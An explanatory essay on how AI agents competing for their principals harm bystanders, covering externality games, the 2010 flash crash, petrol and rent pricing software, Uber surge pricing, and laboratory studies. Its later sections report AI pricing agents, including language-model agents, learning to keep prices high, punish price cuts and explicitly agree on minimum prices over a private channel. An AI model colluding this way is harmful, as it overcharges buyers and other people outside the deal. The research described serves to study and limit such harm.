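# Training competing AI agents to limit harm to bystanders

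## Why competing agents ignore people outside the contest

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In commerce, the agent acts for a person or organisation, called its *principal*, who sets that goal. The principal might be a shop that wants its stock priced, an advertiser that wants space on a web page, or a buyer that wants a better quote from a supplier. Sometimes the other party has an agent too, and the two programs bid, set prices or haggle against each other, often faster than either principal could follow.

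The agents that take part in an auction, market or negotiation are its *players*, and each player's rivals are the other players. A *bystander* is anyone affected by the players' choices who is neither a player nor a player's principal. For example, shoppers pay the prices that two sellers' agents arrive at, and residents live with the traffic that two delivery firms' agents send down their street. Customers count as bystanders to dealings between sellers, even though they are closely connected to the business.

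In economics, an *externality* is an effect of an action on others that the actor's own payoff does not reflect. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) trace many of the familiar AI disaster scenarios to externalities. One party gets the benefit of an action while others bear the harm, particularly people who had no part in the decision. Their everyday examples are pollution, overfishing and traffic.

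### Two firms and a river

Suppose two firms make the same product, and each has an agent running its plant. Every day, without seeing the other's choice, each agent chooses either Clean, which treats the plant's waste water, or Dirty, which lets it run into the river untreated. Dirty saves money and helps the firm take business from a rival that still pays for treatment. A fish farmer downstream loses 3 for each plant that runs Dirty. For simplicity, the farmer is the only outsider affected.

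| Choices | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms together | Fish farmer | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Clean | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A Dirty, B Clean | 6 | 2 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| A Clean, B Dirty | 2 | 6 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Both Dirty | 5 | 5 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

If firm B runs Clean, firm A earns 6 by running Dirty and 4 by running Clean. If B runs Dirty, A earns 5 by running Dirty and 2 by running Clean. A's agent does not need to guess what B will do, because Dirty earns more either way. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. B's agent faces the same payoffs, so Dirty is dominant for it too. Both firms running Dirty is the only *equilibrium* of the game, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. In every other row of the table, at least one firm could earn more by switching alone.

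When A switches from Clean to Dirty, the farmer loses 3 whether B is Clean or Dirty. If B is Clean, A gains 2 and B loses 2. If B is already Dirty, A gains 3 and B loses 1. The losses to B and the farmer are externalities because they don't reduce A's profit. If B was Clean, its agent can respond by switching to Dirty, which raises B's profit from 2 to 5, but the farmer has no way to respond.

When both firms choose Dirty, they get a combined 10, against 8 for any other combination. Dirty is the best choice for the pair as well as for each firm alone, so neither has reason to regret it. But once the farmer is counted, both choosing Dirty is the worst outcome, with a total of 4 for everyone, compared with 8 when both choose Clean.

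That last comparison treats a unit of the farmer's money as equal to a unit of the firms'. The assumption is open to dispute, but the result doesn't hang on it. Both Dirty comes out behind both Clean as long as a unit of the farmer's loss counts for more than a third of a unit of the firms' gain. (The rate at which a bystander's loss counts against an agent's own gain is the *harm weight*.)

### How a missing loss stays missing

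So far the agents have chosen whichever action has the highest payoff. Real agents have to learn to do this, often through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings return an observation, which is whatever the agent can now see, and a *reward*, which is a number. In Ng and colleagues' formal statement, the agent's task is to learn a policy, a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities over the possible actions. The best policy is the one with the largest expected total of future reward. Training adjusts the policy in small steps, making actions that earn more reward more likely.

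Now let A's reward be its daily profit, and let B run Dirty on a fraction *q* of days. On average Clean earns A

4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q*,

and Dirty earns it

6(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 6 − *q*.

The gap between them is 2 + *q*, and it is the only payoff information that training uses. One simple method adjusts a single score, which sets the probability *p* of choosing Dirty, in whichever direction raises expected reward. Each adjustment is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(2 + *q*), which is positive for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, so *p* rises towards 1 whatever B does. The farmer's 3 does not appear in this expression, so changing it to 3,000 would not change the adjustment.

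Giving an agent more information does not fix this, because the observation and the reward are separate inputs, and a loss the agent observes need not affect its reward. An agent may have excellent data on the river, including the dead fish, and use them to predict tomorrow's water level. Training on profit alone also works against any kindness to the farmer that an agent starts with. Clean costs A between 2 and 3 a day, so if an agent initially leans towards Clean (one built on a language model might, from its earlier training), the reward pushes against that leaning every day.

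The one exception is harm that also lowers A's reward. If the farmer sues and the damages reduce A's profit, or if buyers hear about the river and leave, training will respond to the harm. The argument therefore applies most strongly to bystanders who don't know what is happening to them, can't prove who did it, or each lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

### Why better cooperation is not the cure

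This game resembles the prisoner's dilemma but differs from it in one payoff. If the firms earned 3 each instead of 5 when both chose Dirty, and the other payoffs stayed the same, Dirty would still be the better choice whatever the rival did (6 against 4, and 3 against 2). Both choosing Dirty would therefore still be the only equilibrium, but the firms would end up with 3 each when they could have had 4. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma the same way, with defection dominant for each agent and mutual cooperation best for the pair.

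In that game, cooperation solves the problem. A binding contract to run Clean makes both firms better off. If they play every day, they may not need the contract, because each can respond to the other's Dirty day by running Dirty on later days, and the prospect of losing future profits can be enough to keep both on Clean. The farmer also benefits, although neither firm considered the farmer's interests.

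Each of these remedies fails once the profit from both running Dirty is restored to 5 per firm. Two firms free to sign a binding contract will sign one to run Dirty. Training both agents on a shared reward, the sum of the two profits, doesn't help either, because the sum is 10 when both run Dirty and 8 otherwise. Repetition fails because a firm can guarantee itself at least 5 a day by running Dirty every day, whatever its rival does, but earns only 4 a day when both run Clean. No threat can hold a firm to an arrangement that gives it less than it can secure on its own, so patience and reciprocity, which can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, don't work here.

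Cooperation can also cause harm that rivalry would not. Suppose the Dirty process needs a discharge pipe too expensive for one firm, so that a firm going Dirty alone earns only 3 while its Clean rival still earns 4. Both firms choosing Clean is now an equilibrium, and the farmer is safe as long as the firms cannot coordinate. If they can communicate, they can share the pipe and earn 5 each, while the farmer loses 6. A more familiar example is sellers who learn to stop undercutting one another. They escape a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices.

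Much of the research on how AI agents behave towards one another starts from the prisoner's dilemma, and its vocabulary keeps that game's assumption that only the players count. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* defines cooperation problems as situations in which rational agents fail to reach mutually beneficial outcomes. Among the properties it lists for researchers to potentially measure is whether an agent actively looks for Pareto improvements, changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Foundation does not claim that these properties are always desirable, and the river example shows why. If only the firms count, moving from both Clean to both Dirty is a Pareto improvement, since each firm's payoff rises from 4 to 5, and an agent good at finding Pareto improvements would find it.

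The formal definitions have the same gap. Hua and colleagues, for example, begin with a polluting firm and define society's welfare as the sum of all firms' profits plus a separate term for effects outside the market, such as pollution or new jobs. In their reinforcement learning version, an externality is an effect on others that an agent's own reward does not reflect. They drop the separate term because each agent's influence already shows up in the other agents' rewards, so social welfare becomes the sum of the agents' rewards. This definition is sound if the agents are the only ones affected.

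But the farmer has no reward, and so is left out of the sum. Hua and colleagues measure an agent's externality as how far the total falls below its maximum when that agent departs from the best joint plan. In the river example, where the sum includes only the two firms, the best plan is for both to run Dirty, for a total of 10. If one firm runs Clean instead, the total falls to 8, so the measured externality of *Clean* is 2. A tax based on that measure would therefore fall on the firm that treats its waste.

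The same mathematics can account for the farmer. Ng and colleagues mention that a shared resource, such as a fishery, can be represented as an extra agent that has no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. A designer could represent the farmer in the same way. The best total would then be 8, when both firms choose Clean. If one firm moved to Dirty, the total would fall to 5, and the measured externality would be 3, exactly the farmer's loss. Adding the farmer is technically trivial, but a person has to know the farmer exists and decide that the farmer belongs in the sum.

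This argument is about incentives and does not predict what a given agent will do. The Cooperative AI Foundation is sceptical of experiments that put language models through such games, because small changes in wording can change the result. The classic games are also probably in the training data, some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and apparent cooperation may only mean that a model lacked the strategic skill to pursue its goal. This last problem should fade as agents improve, but a more capable profit-seeking agent will also choose Dirty, and so harm the farmer, more reliably.

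### Deals that take from people outside the room

People strike bargains of this kind too. In negotiation research, integration means finding a deal that leaves both sides better off, rather than fighting over a fixed amount. In *Parasitic Integration* (1997), James Gillespie and Max Bazerman pointed out that the extra value sometimes comes from people outside the negotiation, and called this parasitic integration. Bazerman later used the phrase "parasitic value creation". *Dealmaking*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, explains it as the tendency to look so narrowly for benefits to the negotiators that one overlooks the harm to outsiders. The article lists collusion, cheating and theft as types.

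Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel describe an example in their book *Blind Spots* (2011). The drug company Merck sold two effective but slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, and kept making them for Ovation under contract. Ovation raised the prices at least tenfold.

If the drugs earned too little, Merck could have raised the prices itself. According to the Program on Negotiation, Merck probably sold them because the sale profited both companies and spared it the bad publicity of a steep price rise on cancer medicine. Ovation had a history of buying slow-selling drugs from larger firms and charging more for them. In the river example's terms, the two companies are the players, and patients and whoever pays their bills are the bystanders. Both companies gained by cooperating, so a negotiation course that scored only the two of them would have to rate the deal highly.

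The tenfold price increase alone doesn't show how much harm the patients suffered, because that depends on what Merck would otherwise have done. If Merck would have kept selling the drugs at the old price, the whole increase is a loss to patients. If it was about to stop production, an expensive drug may have been better for them than none. The Program on Negotiation leaves open whether the increase was justified and objects only to the use of a sale to hide it.

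Hiding a price rise behind a sale to another firm seems to work. Bazerman and three Harvard colleagues, Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam and Joshua Greene, ran an experiment modelled on the case. Participants judged a price rise that followed such a sale more leniently than a direct one, even though the indirect rise was much larger. A different group, who saw both versions side by side, did recognise the indirect rise as ethically problematic.

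Bazerman advises negotiators to ask whether an agreement brings a net gain to society. If it does, he thinks they should generally feel good about signing, even if it hurts someone. The firms on the river fail that test, because moving from both Clean to both Dirty earns them 2 more in total and costs the farmer 6. Bazerman's other recommendations are mostly about attention, such as thinking about customers and society while preparing and asking an adviser who has no stake in the outcome. That makes sense for people, who can overlook an outsider and still care once somebody points the outsider out, as the second group in the experiment did. It does much less for an agent that has learned from profit alone, which can have the farmer's losses in its data every day and still run Dirty. The advice is more useful to the principal, who chose profit as the reward and can choose something else.

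## Incidents in automated trading and pricing

Companies let programs make trading and pricing decisions long before language models could. Some of these decisions led to official investigations or lawsuits, which left detailed records of who lost and why. The programs were narrower than today's AI agents, but they also pursued goals set by a principal, and some of the losses fell on people who had no say in those goals.

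Harm arose when fast programs triggered reactions in one another, when pricing software weakened competition between sellers, and when an automatic pricing rule kept running as usual during an emergency. Better training could have prevented some of this harm, but preventing some of it would have taken a market-wide rule.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

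Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. Much of the trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in that market had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

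The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold only small positions. They built up about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Their buying and reselling raised the trading volume, which caused the fund's program to sell faster.

A simple model shows how such a loop can run away. Suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute whatever happens, and each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades, counting the sale itself and any reselling. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, total volume is *B* + *ms*, so in the next minute it sells

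0.09(*B* + *ms*).

With no reselling, *m* is 1 and the program settles at selling about 0.1*B* contracts a minute. If *m* is 10, it settles at 0.9*B*, about nine times as many. If *m* is above 11.1, its sales grow every minute without limit. Capping the program's sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume does little to restrain it when its own selling creates the volume.

In the 15 seconds or so after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings because they resold almost everything they bought. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds, and the waiting buy orders dropped to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program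 kept selling until about 2:51.

By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far. When the programs stopped, staff had to work out whether the prices were real and how much risk their firms could bear, and a significant number of firms withdrew altogether. In some shares the only remaining quotes were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms don't expect anyone to accept but post to meet a duty to quote at all times. Orders to sell at the best available price went through at a penny a share, and some orders to buy at $100,000.

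Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. They let trades with smaller price differences stand, so an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price could not undo the sale.

Many of those who lost money were small investors with stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell a share if its price falls below a set level. In a speech that September, *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, the SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), estimated that more than $2 billion of these investors' stop-loss orders were triggered in that half hour. As an illustration, she calculated that they would have lost more than $200 million if each order had sold at 10% below the day's closing price. These investors took part in the share market, but they were bystanders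 to the futures trading that started the fall.

### The dispute over what caused it

CME Group (2010), the Chicago exchange's owner, rejected the emphasis on the fund's order. It pointed out that the order made up less than 9% of trading while it was running, and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest. More than half of the order went through while prices were rising.

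Those percentages understate the order's importance, because total volume includes contracts that high-frequency traders were passing back and forth. A better comparison is with investors who intended to hold their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, by the regulators' count, the sellers among them sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund's program accounted for 35,000 of those sales, more than the 30,000 gap between the two. Prices might still have fallen sharply without the program, since the market was thin and other investors were selling too.

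The role of high-frequency traders is also contested. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade by account for that day and the three days before to compare, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price. The pattern was the same in the crash as on the earlier days, so the traders' programs were working normally. But on a normal day these traders tended to buy in the same seconds that the price rose and sell when it fell, the opposite of what a traditional market maker does. They also had little capacity to absorb a large sale. All the short-term intermediaries together, fast and slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts net, against the 75,000 for sale.

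The CFTC later attributed the crash to manipulative trading by one person in the same futures market, according to The DESK's *CFTC & SEC*. Both accounts could be true, since manipulation could have weakened the market before a large sale overwhelmed it. It is therefore unsafe to blame the whole event on any one program.

### Why the remedy was a pause for everyone

Training could have improved the fund's program. The fund itself loses money when it sells at low prices, so a reward based on the price received would have favored slower selling, even without a penalty for harming bystanders.

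It is harder to see how training could have helped with the other programs. A high-frequency trader that limits its holdings is managing its risk sensibly. If one firm had trained its agent to protect small investors by buying throughout the fall, that agent would have had to take on 30,000 contracts to close the gap, five times the intermediaries' peak combined holdings. The firms that switched off their programs were also being careful, and the damage came from so many doing it at once. A market-wide pause gives everyone time to check prices and place orders, and no firm loses business to a rival by stopping.

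From June 2010, regulators tested trading pauses on individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the US for five minutes. The trial expanded to more shares in September. In April 2013, "limit up-limit down" replaced it. This system blocks trades outside a price band and pauses trading when a larger move seems genuine. The SEC also tightened the older safeguards that halt the entire market, which had not been triggered on 6 May 2010. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the new triggers as falls of 7, 13 and 20% from the previous day's close, down from 10, 20 and 30%.

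The evidence on the price bands is mostly favourable. When the SEC (2019) made them permanent, it cited its own economists' finding that the bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings compared with the earlier pauses, though the result depended on the method used. Another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades in one group of securities, but it covered a period before the exchanges corrected a fault in how they set the bands. After turbulent trading on 24 August 2015, the exchanges had to change how shares reopen to prevent one pause from leading straight to another. The bands need to be narrow enough to block absurd trades but wide enough to allow price changes that reflect real news.

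### Petrol stations that both use pricing software

The harm from weaker competition is less visible, because customers can't tell what the price would otherwise have been. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the difference between the pump and wholesale prices.

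Because the researchers had no list of stations that had bought the software, they looked for a sudden, lasting change in each station's pricing habits, such as how often it changed its prices and how fast it reacted to a rival. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software spread.

A simple comparison of users with non-users could still mislead, because a station might buy the software in response to changes in its local market, and those changes might also affect its margin. The team therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station. A head office that introduces software across its network is less likely to be responding to conditions in one station's local market.

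Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations with a local competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. A 2020 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated the increase at 28% in two-station markets. That figure comes from an early draft, so it is best treated as approximate. It is a percentage of the margin, not the pump price, so on a margin of 8 cents a litre, motorists would pay a little over 2 cents a litre more.

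Which stations gained is more informative than how much they gained. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, a station with no competitor should have gained, and so should a station that adopted it when its only rival had not. Margins rose only where every rival had the software, which suggests that the programs stopped competing as hard. Laboratory studies have produced the same result with learning programs that nobody told to cooperate. But the petrol data don't show what each owner told the software to do, or how the prices rose. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the same researchers, also discusses a different route, in which competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier. The researchers conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

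Training might help here, because margins didn't rise where only one of two stations used the software. One seller that keeps competing may be enough to protect the customers of both. An agent trained to weigh motorists' losses against its owner's profit might be that seller, although the study compared stations with and without software and did not test software with different goals. The obstacle is that the owner would have to give up the higher margin. Competition law is a poor substitute for such training, since it mostly targets agreements, and two programs that only react to each other's posted prices may never make one.

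### RealPage and shared rent data

In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reported that, according to prosecutors, the software used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them compete less and charge more. According to the government's account in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software also had features that limited rent decreases and aligned competitors' prices, and RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

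The petrol-pricing programs might have reached higher prices just by tracking each other's prices. According to the government, RealPage's customers didn't need to track each other, because RealPage held their private data and advised them all.

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' non-public data to recommend rents, and to end the market surveys it used to gather such data. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor and, the Justice Department said, agreed to cooperate in the case against landlords who had used the software. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

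Renters had filed their own lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. A court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The two sides agreed on this sum, which doesn't measure how much extra the renters had paid.

Both cases settled, so neither produced a verdict on whether this kind of shared pricing software breaks antitrust law. In July 2026 a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents already covered by the private settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District's separate case was due before a jury in March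 2027, but the judge has since cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. New York and California both passed laws on shared pricing algorithms in October 2025, and New York's law applies specifically to rents.

The federal settlement may not change much. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from the law firm Taft, told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". The settlement restricts the data that go into the software but not the software's goal. Restricting data is a sensible approach for a market rule, since a monitor can check which data a program uses far more easily than why it recommended a certain rent. But a program that uses only public prices can still learn not to undercut its rivals, so a rule like this would not prevent the pattern at the petrol stations.

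Retraining the software would be a poor substitute for the data rule, because the developer would have to work out the competitive level of rents before it could penalise recommendations that push rents above it. It would then have to sell the retrained software to landlords who want more revenue.

### Surge pricing during the Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people tried to get out of the area. The ride-hailing company Uber set its fares with an algorithm that raised them when demand was high, CNN (2014) reported. Higher fares are supposed to bring more drivers to the area. Fares out of the centre rose to a minimum of A$100, and one passenger paid $145, according to IBTimes UK's *Sydney siege*.

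One company's pricing rule caused this without competing against another program. The rule raised fares during a siege, as it always did when many people wanted a car. A siege and the end of a concert can look the same in demand figures, and the rule had no other information to tell them apart.

Uber at first defended the higher fares as a way to attract drivers, but within an hour it offered free rides out of the centre and refunds to those who had already paid the higher fares. It later apologised, calling its failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision". The refunds couldn't help anyone who had seen a A$100 fare and decided not to take the ride.

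The company's prices had doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and in July 2014 it announced a cap on fares during emergencies in the United States. The Conversation noted that the company didn't apply that policy in Sydney five months later.

This kind of harm is the easiest of the three to remove by changing the program, because a single company controls the program and gives up little by suspending surge pricing for a few hours. The program would need data showing that an emergency was under way, and its reward or rules would have to penalize high fares during it. With the data alone, a program designed to maximize profit might charge frightened people more.

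A price cap alone also removes the incentive for drivers to come. Uber eventually avoided this by separating what passengers paid from what drivers earned. The Next Web (2014) reported that passengers rode free and the company paid for the rides. An agent could learn to make that kind of choice, but emergencies are rare and varied, so it would have few real examples to learn from. A standing rule is safer, as long as somebody tells the company when to apply it.

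Years after the siege, following a breakdown of Sydney's train network, the state government and Uber agreed on a direct line between the company's security centre and the state's transport control room. NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* describes its first use, during a fire beside Central Station, when Uber monitored fares and immediately limited surge pricing.

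## How profit-seeking agents learn to keep prices high

Laboratory markets can show how pricing programs come to keep prices high, which the German petrol data did not. A researcher who builds the market knows what instructions each seller's agent received, what it could see and what the competitive price would be. In these experiments, sellers' agents often keep prices high without being told to, and overcharging buyers like this is the best-measured way in which players harm bystanders.

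### What buyers lose

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them 10, and set prices in whole units. Nobody will pay 20, and each price cut of 1 below 20 brings in ten more buyers a day. Everyone goes to the cheaper shop, and the shops split the sales if their prices are equal. A buyer's surplus is the most that buyer would have paid minus the actual price.

| Price at both shops | Kettles sold | Shops' combined profit | Buyers' total surplus |
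|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90 | 90 | 405 |
| 13 | 70 | 210 | 245 |
| 15 | 50 | 250 | 125 |
| 19 | 10 | 90 | 5 |

The shops' combined profit is highest at a price of 15, where each earns 125 a day. But if one cuts its price to 14, it makes all 60 sales and earns 240 that day. A shop can gain the same way by undercutting at 14, 13 and 12, so competition pushes the price down to 11, the lowest that leaves any profit.

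If the price is 15 instead of 11, the 50 people who still buy pay 4 more each, or 200 in all. Another 40 people go without a kettle. They were willing to pay 13 on average, so they lose an average of 2 each, or 80 in all. Customers lose 280 in total and the shops gain 160, so the higher price does more harm than good if the harm weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

These shops are in a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the two firms on the river, so repetition can keep them cooperating at the buyers' expense. Suppose each shop would answer any price cut by charging 11 from then on. A shop that cuts its price from 15 to 14 earns 240 on the first day and 45 on each later day, instead of 125 every day. After three days it has earned 330, when it would have earned 375 by staying at 15. A shop that expects this punishment and cares about next week's profit should keep its price at 15.

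### Learning to punish a price cut

Before 2020, researchers had already seen simulated sellers reach high prices. But in some of those simulations the sellers had no memory, so they could not have punished a rival's price cut. They may simply have been bad at pricing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that could distinguish collusion from bad pricing.

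Their basic market has two sellers with slightly different products, so a seller that charges more loses some but not all of its customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of scores. The rows are the situations the program can be in, here the two prices from the previous round. The columns are the prices it can charge next. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. Each score estimates the profit from charging that price in that situation, including later profit. After every round the program updates the one score it has just used:

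new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best score in the new situation).

The learning rate *α* sets how much one round can change the score, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts. The last term accounts for a rival's retaliation. If a price cut leads to a situation in which the rival also charges little, the best score in that situation is low, which lowers the score for cutting. The programs choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time.

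To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated a *profit gain*,

*Δ* = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π* is the average profit per firm, *π*ᴺ the profit under competition and *π*ᴹ the profit under monopoly. Competition scores 0 and monopoly 1. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimenting, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

The researchers then forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for a single round. In one common case, both programs had settled at 1.78. After the forced cut, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4% on average, with later profits discounted. Across all the pairs, more than 95% of such cuts reduced that program's profit.

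This is milder than the permanent punishment in the kettle example, and probably better suited to programs that learn by experimenting. If one accidental price cut ended cooperation for good, the programs would soon stop cooperating.

Two further tests make bad pricing an unlikely explanation. When the programs had no memory of past prices, the profit gain was modest. When *δ* was 0.35, so that future profit counted for little, the gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the available prices could account for most of that. The programs stopped competing only when punishment was possible and mattered to them.

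### Traders who hold back together

In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds of learning to settle, which is more than a year and a half at one price a minute. But Calvano and colleagues point out that programs in financial markets could interact millions of times within days or even hours.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which speculators have private information about what an asset is worth and learn to trade on it by reinforcement learning. A speculator that buys heavily on good news drives the price up, which reveals its information. If several have the same news, each is tempted to buy more before the others do, and this competition brings the price close to the asset's true value. The AI speculators learned to trade less heavily and earned more than they would have by competing,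 without any agreement or communication. Less informed investors on the other side of those trades pay for the extra profit, and the market price becomes a less accurate guide to the asset's value for everyone who relies on it.

Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. The first resembles the punishments in the pricing experiment. A suspicious price movement triggers a period of aggressive trading, which makes it costly to abandon the cautious strategy. This works when there is little random trading to hide who caused the movement. The second is a flaw in learning. A program that trades aggressively and has bad luck may rate the strategy as poor and then try it too rarely to discover the mistake. If all the speculators make the same mistake, they all trade cautiously, and an investigator looking for threats or punishments would find none.

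Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means having a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves rule out any agreement or intent. He has a point about the ordinary meaning, and it could matter in court. But investors lose the same amount whether the speculators agreed to hold back or learned to.

Dou and Goldstein have since turned to AI systems that plan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. This would be a more active kind of harm than holding back to hide information, because the speculators would be provoking other people into bad trades.

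### Sellers built on language models

A language model has already learned from a huge body of text, so a firm can use it without the long training period needed by a Q-learning program, which starts out knowing nothing about markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for 300 rounds in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written in the previous round. The agents could not communicate.

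The agent's instructions, or *prompt*, were to maximise the user's long-run profit and explore different pricing strategies. One version ended with an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other ended with encouragement to consider risky or aggressive options to gather data, and a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither version mentioned coordination, retaliation or price wars.

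Both versions led to prices above the competitive 1.47. With the reminder about selling more, the average over the last 50 rounds was 1.69. With the ending about profitability, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with either prompt answered yes every time the researchers asked whether undercutting typically sells more, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on, not what they knew. A shopkeeper could easily choose the version that costs buyers more without meaning any harm.

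Agents given the prompt that led to higher prices wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To check whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an early round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain both results, because the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. Fear of a price war therefore explains part of the high price, but an effect this small leaves much of it unexplained.

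The problem persisted when the team repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, using the prompt about profitability. The average price was 1.79, and average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Bidding agents can also keep prices low at a seller's expense. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two agents valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid, so competition should push bids up to the item's full value. When told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, so the seller received about 23% less than the item was worth to the bidders. When told that higher bids win more often, each agent earned 0.6%.

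Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all 10 wholesale. In versions where the agents could talk over a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses.

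Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public price board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence. Sellers with identical costs would also match prices if they competed fiercely, though at a price close to 10. Anthropic's account doesn't give the price level, so we can't tell how much buyers lost. The private-channel result is much clearer, because the agents said explicitly what they were doing.

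### What changes when the sellers use different models

All the sellers in these experiments ran on similar programs, which may make it easier for them to settle on the same price. Anthropic found agents making the same choice in a separate software task, where 18 of 30 independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Real competitors, however, may buy their programs from different suppliers.

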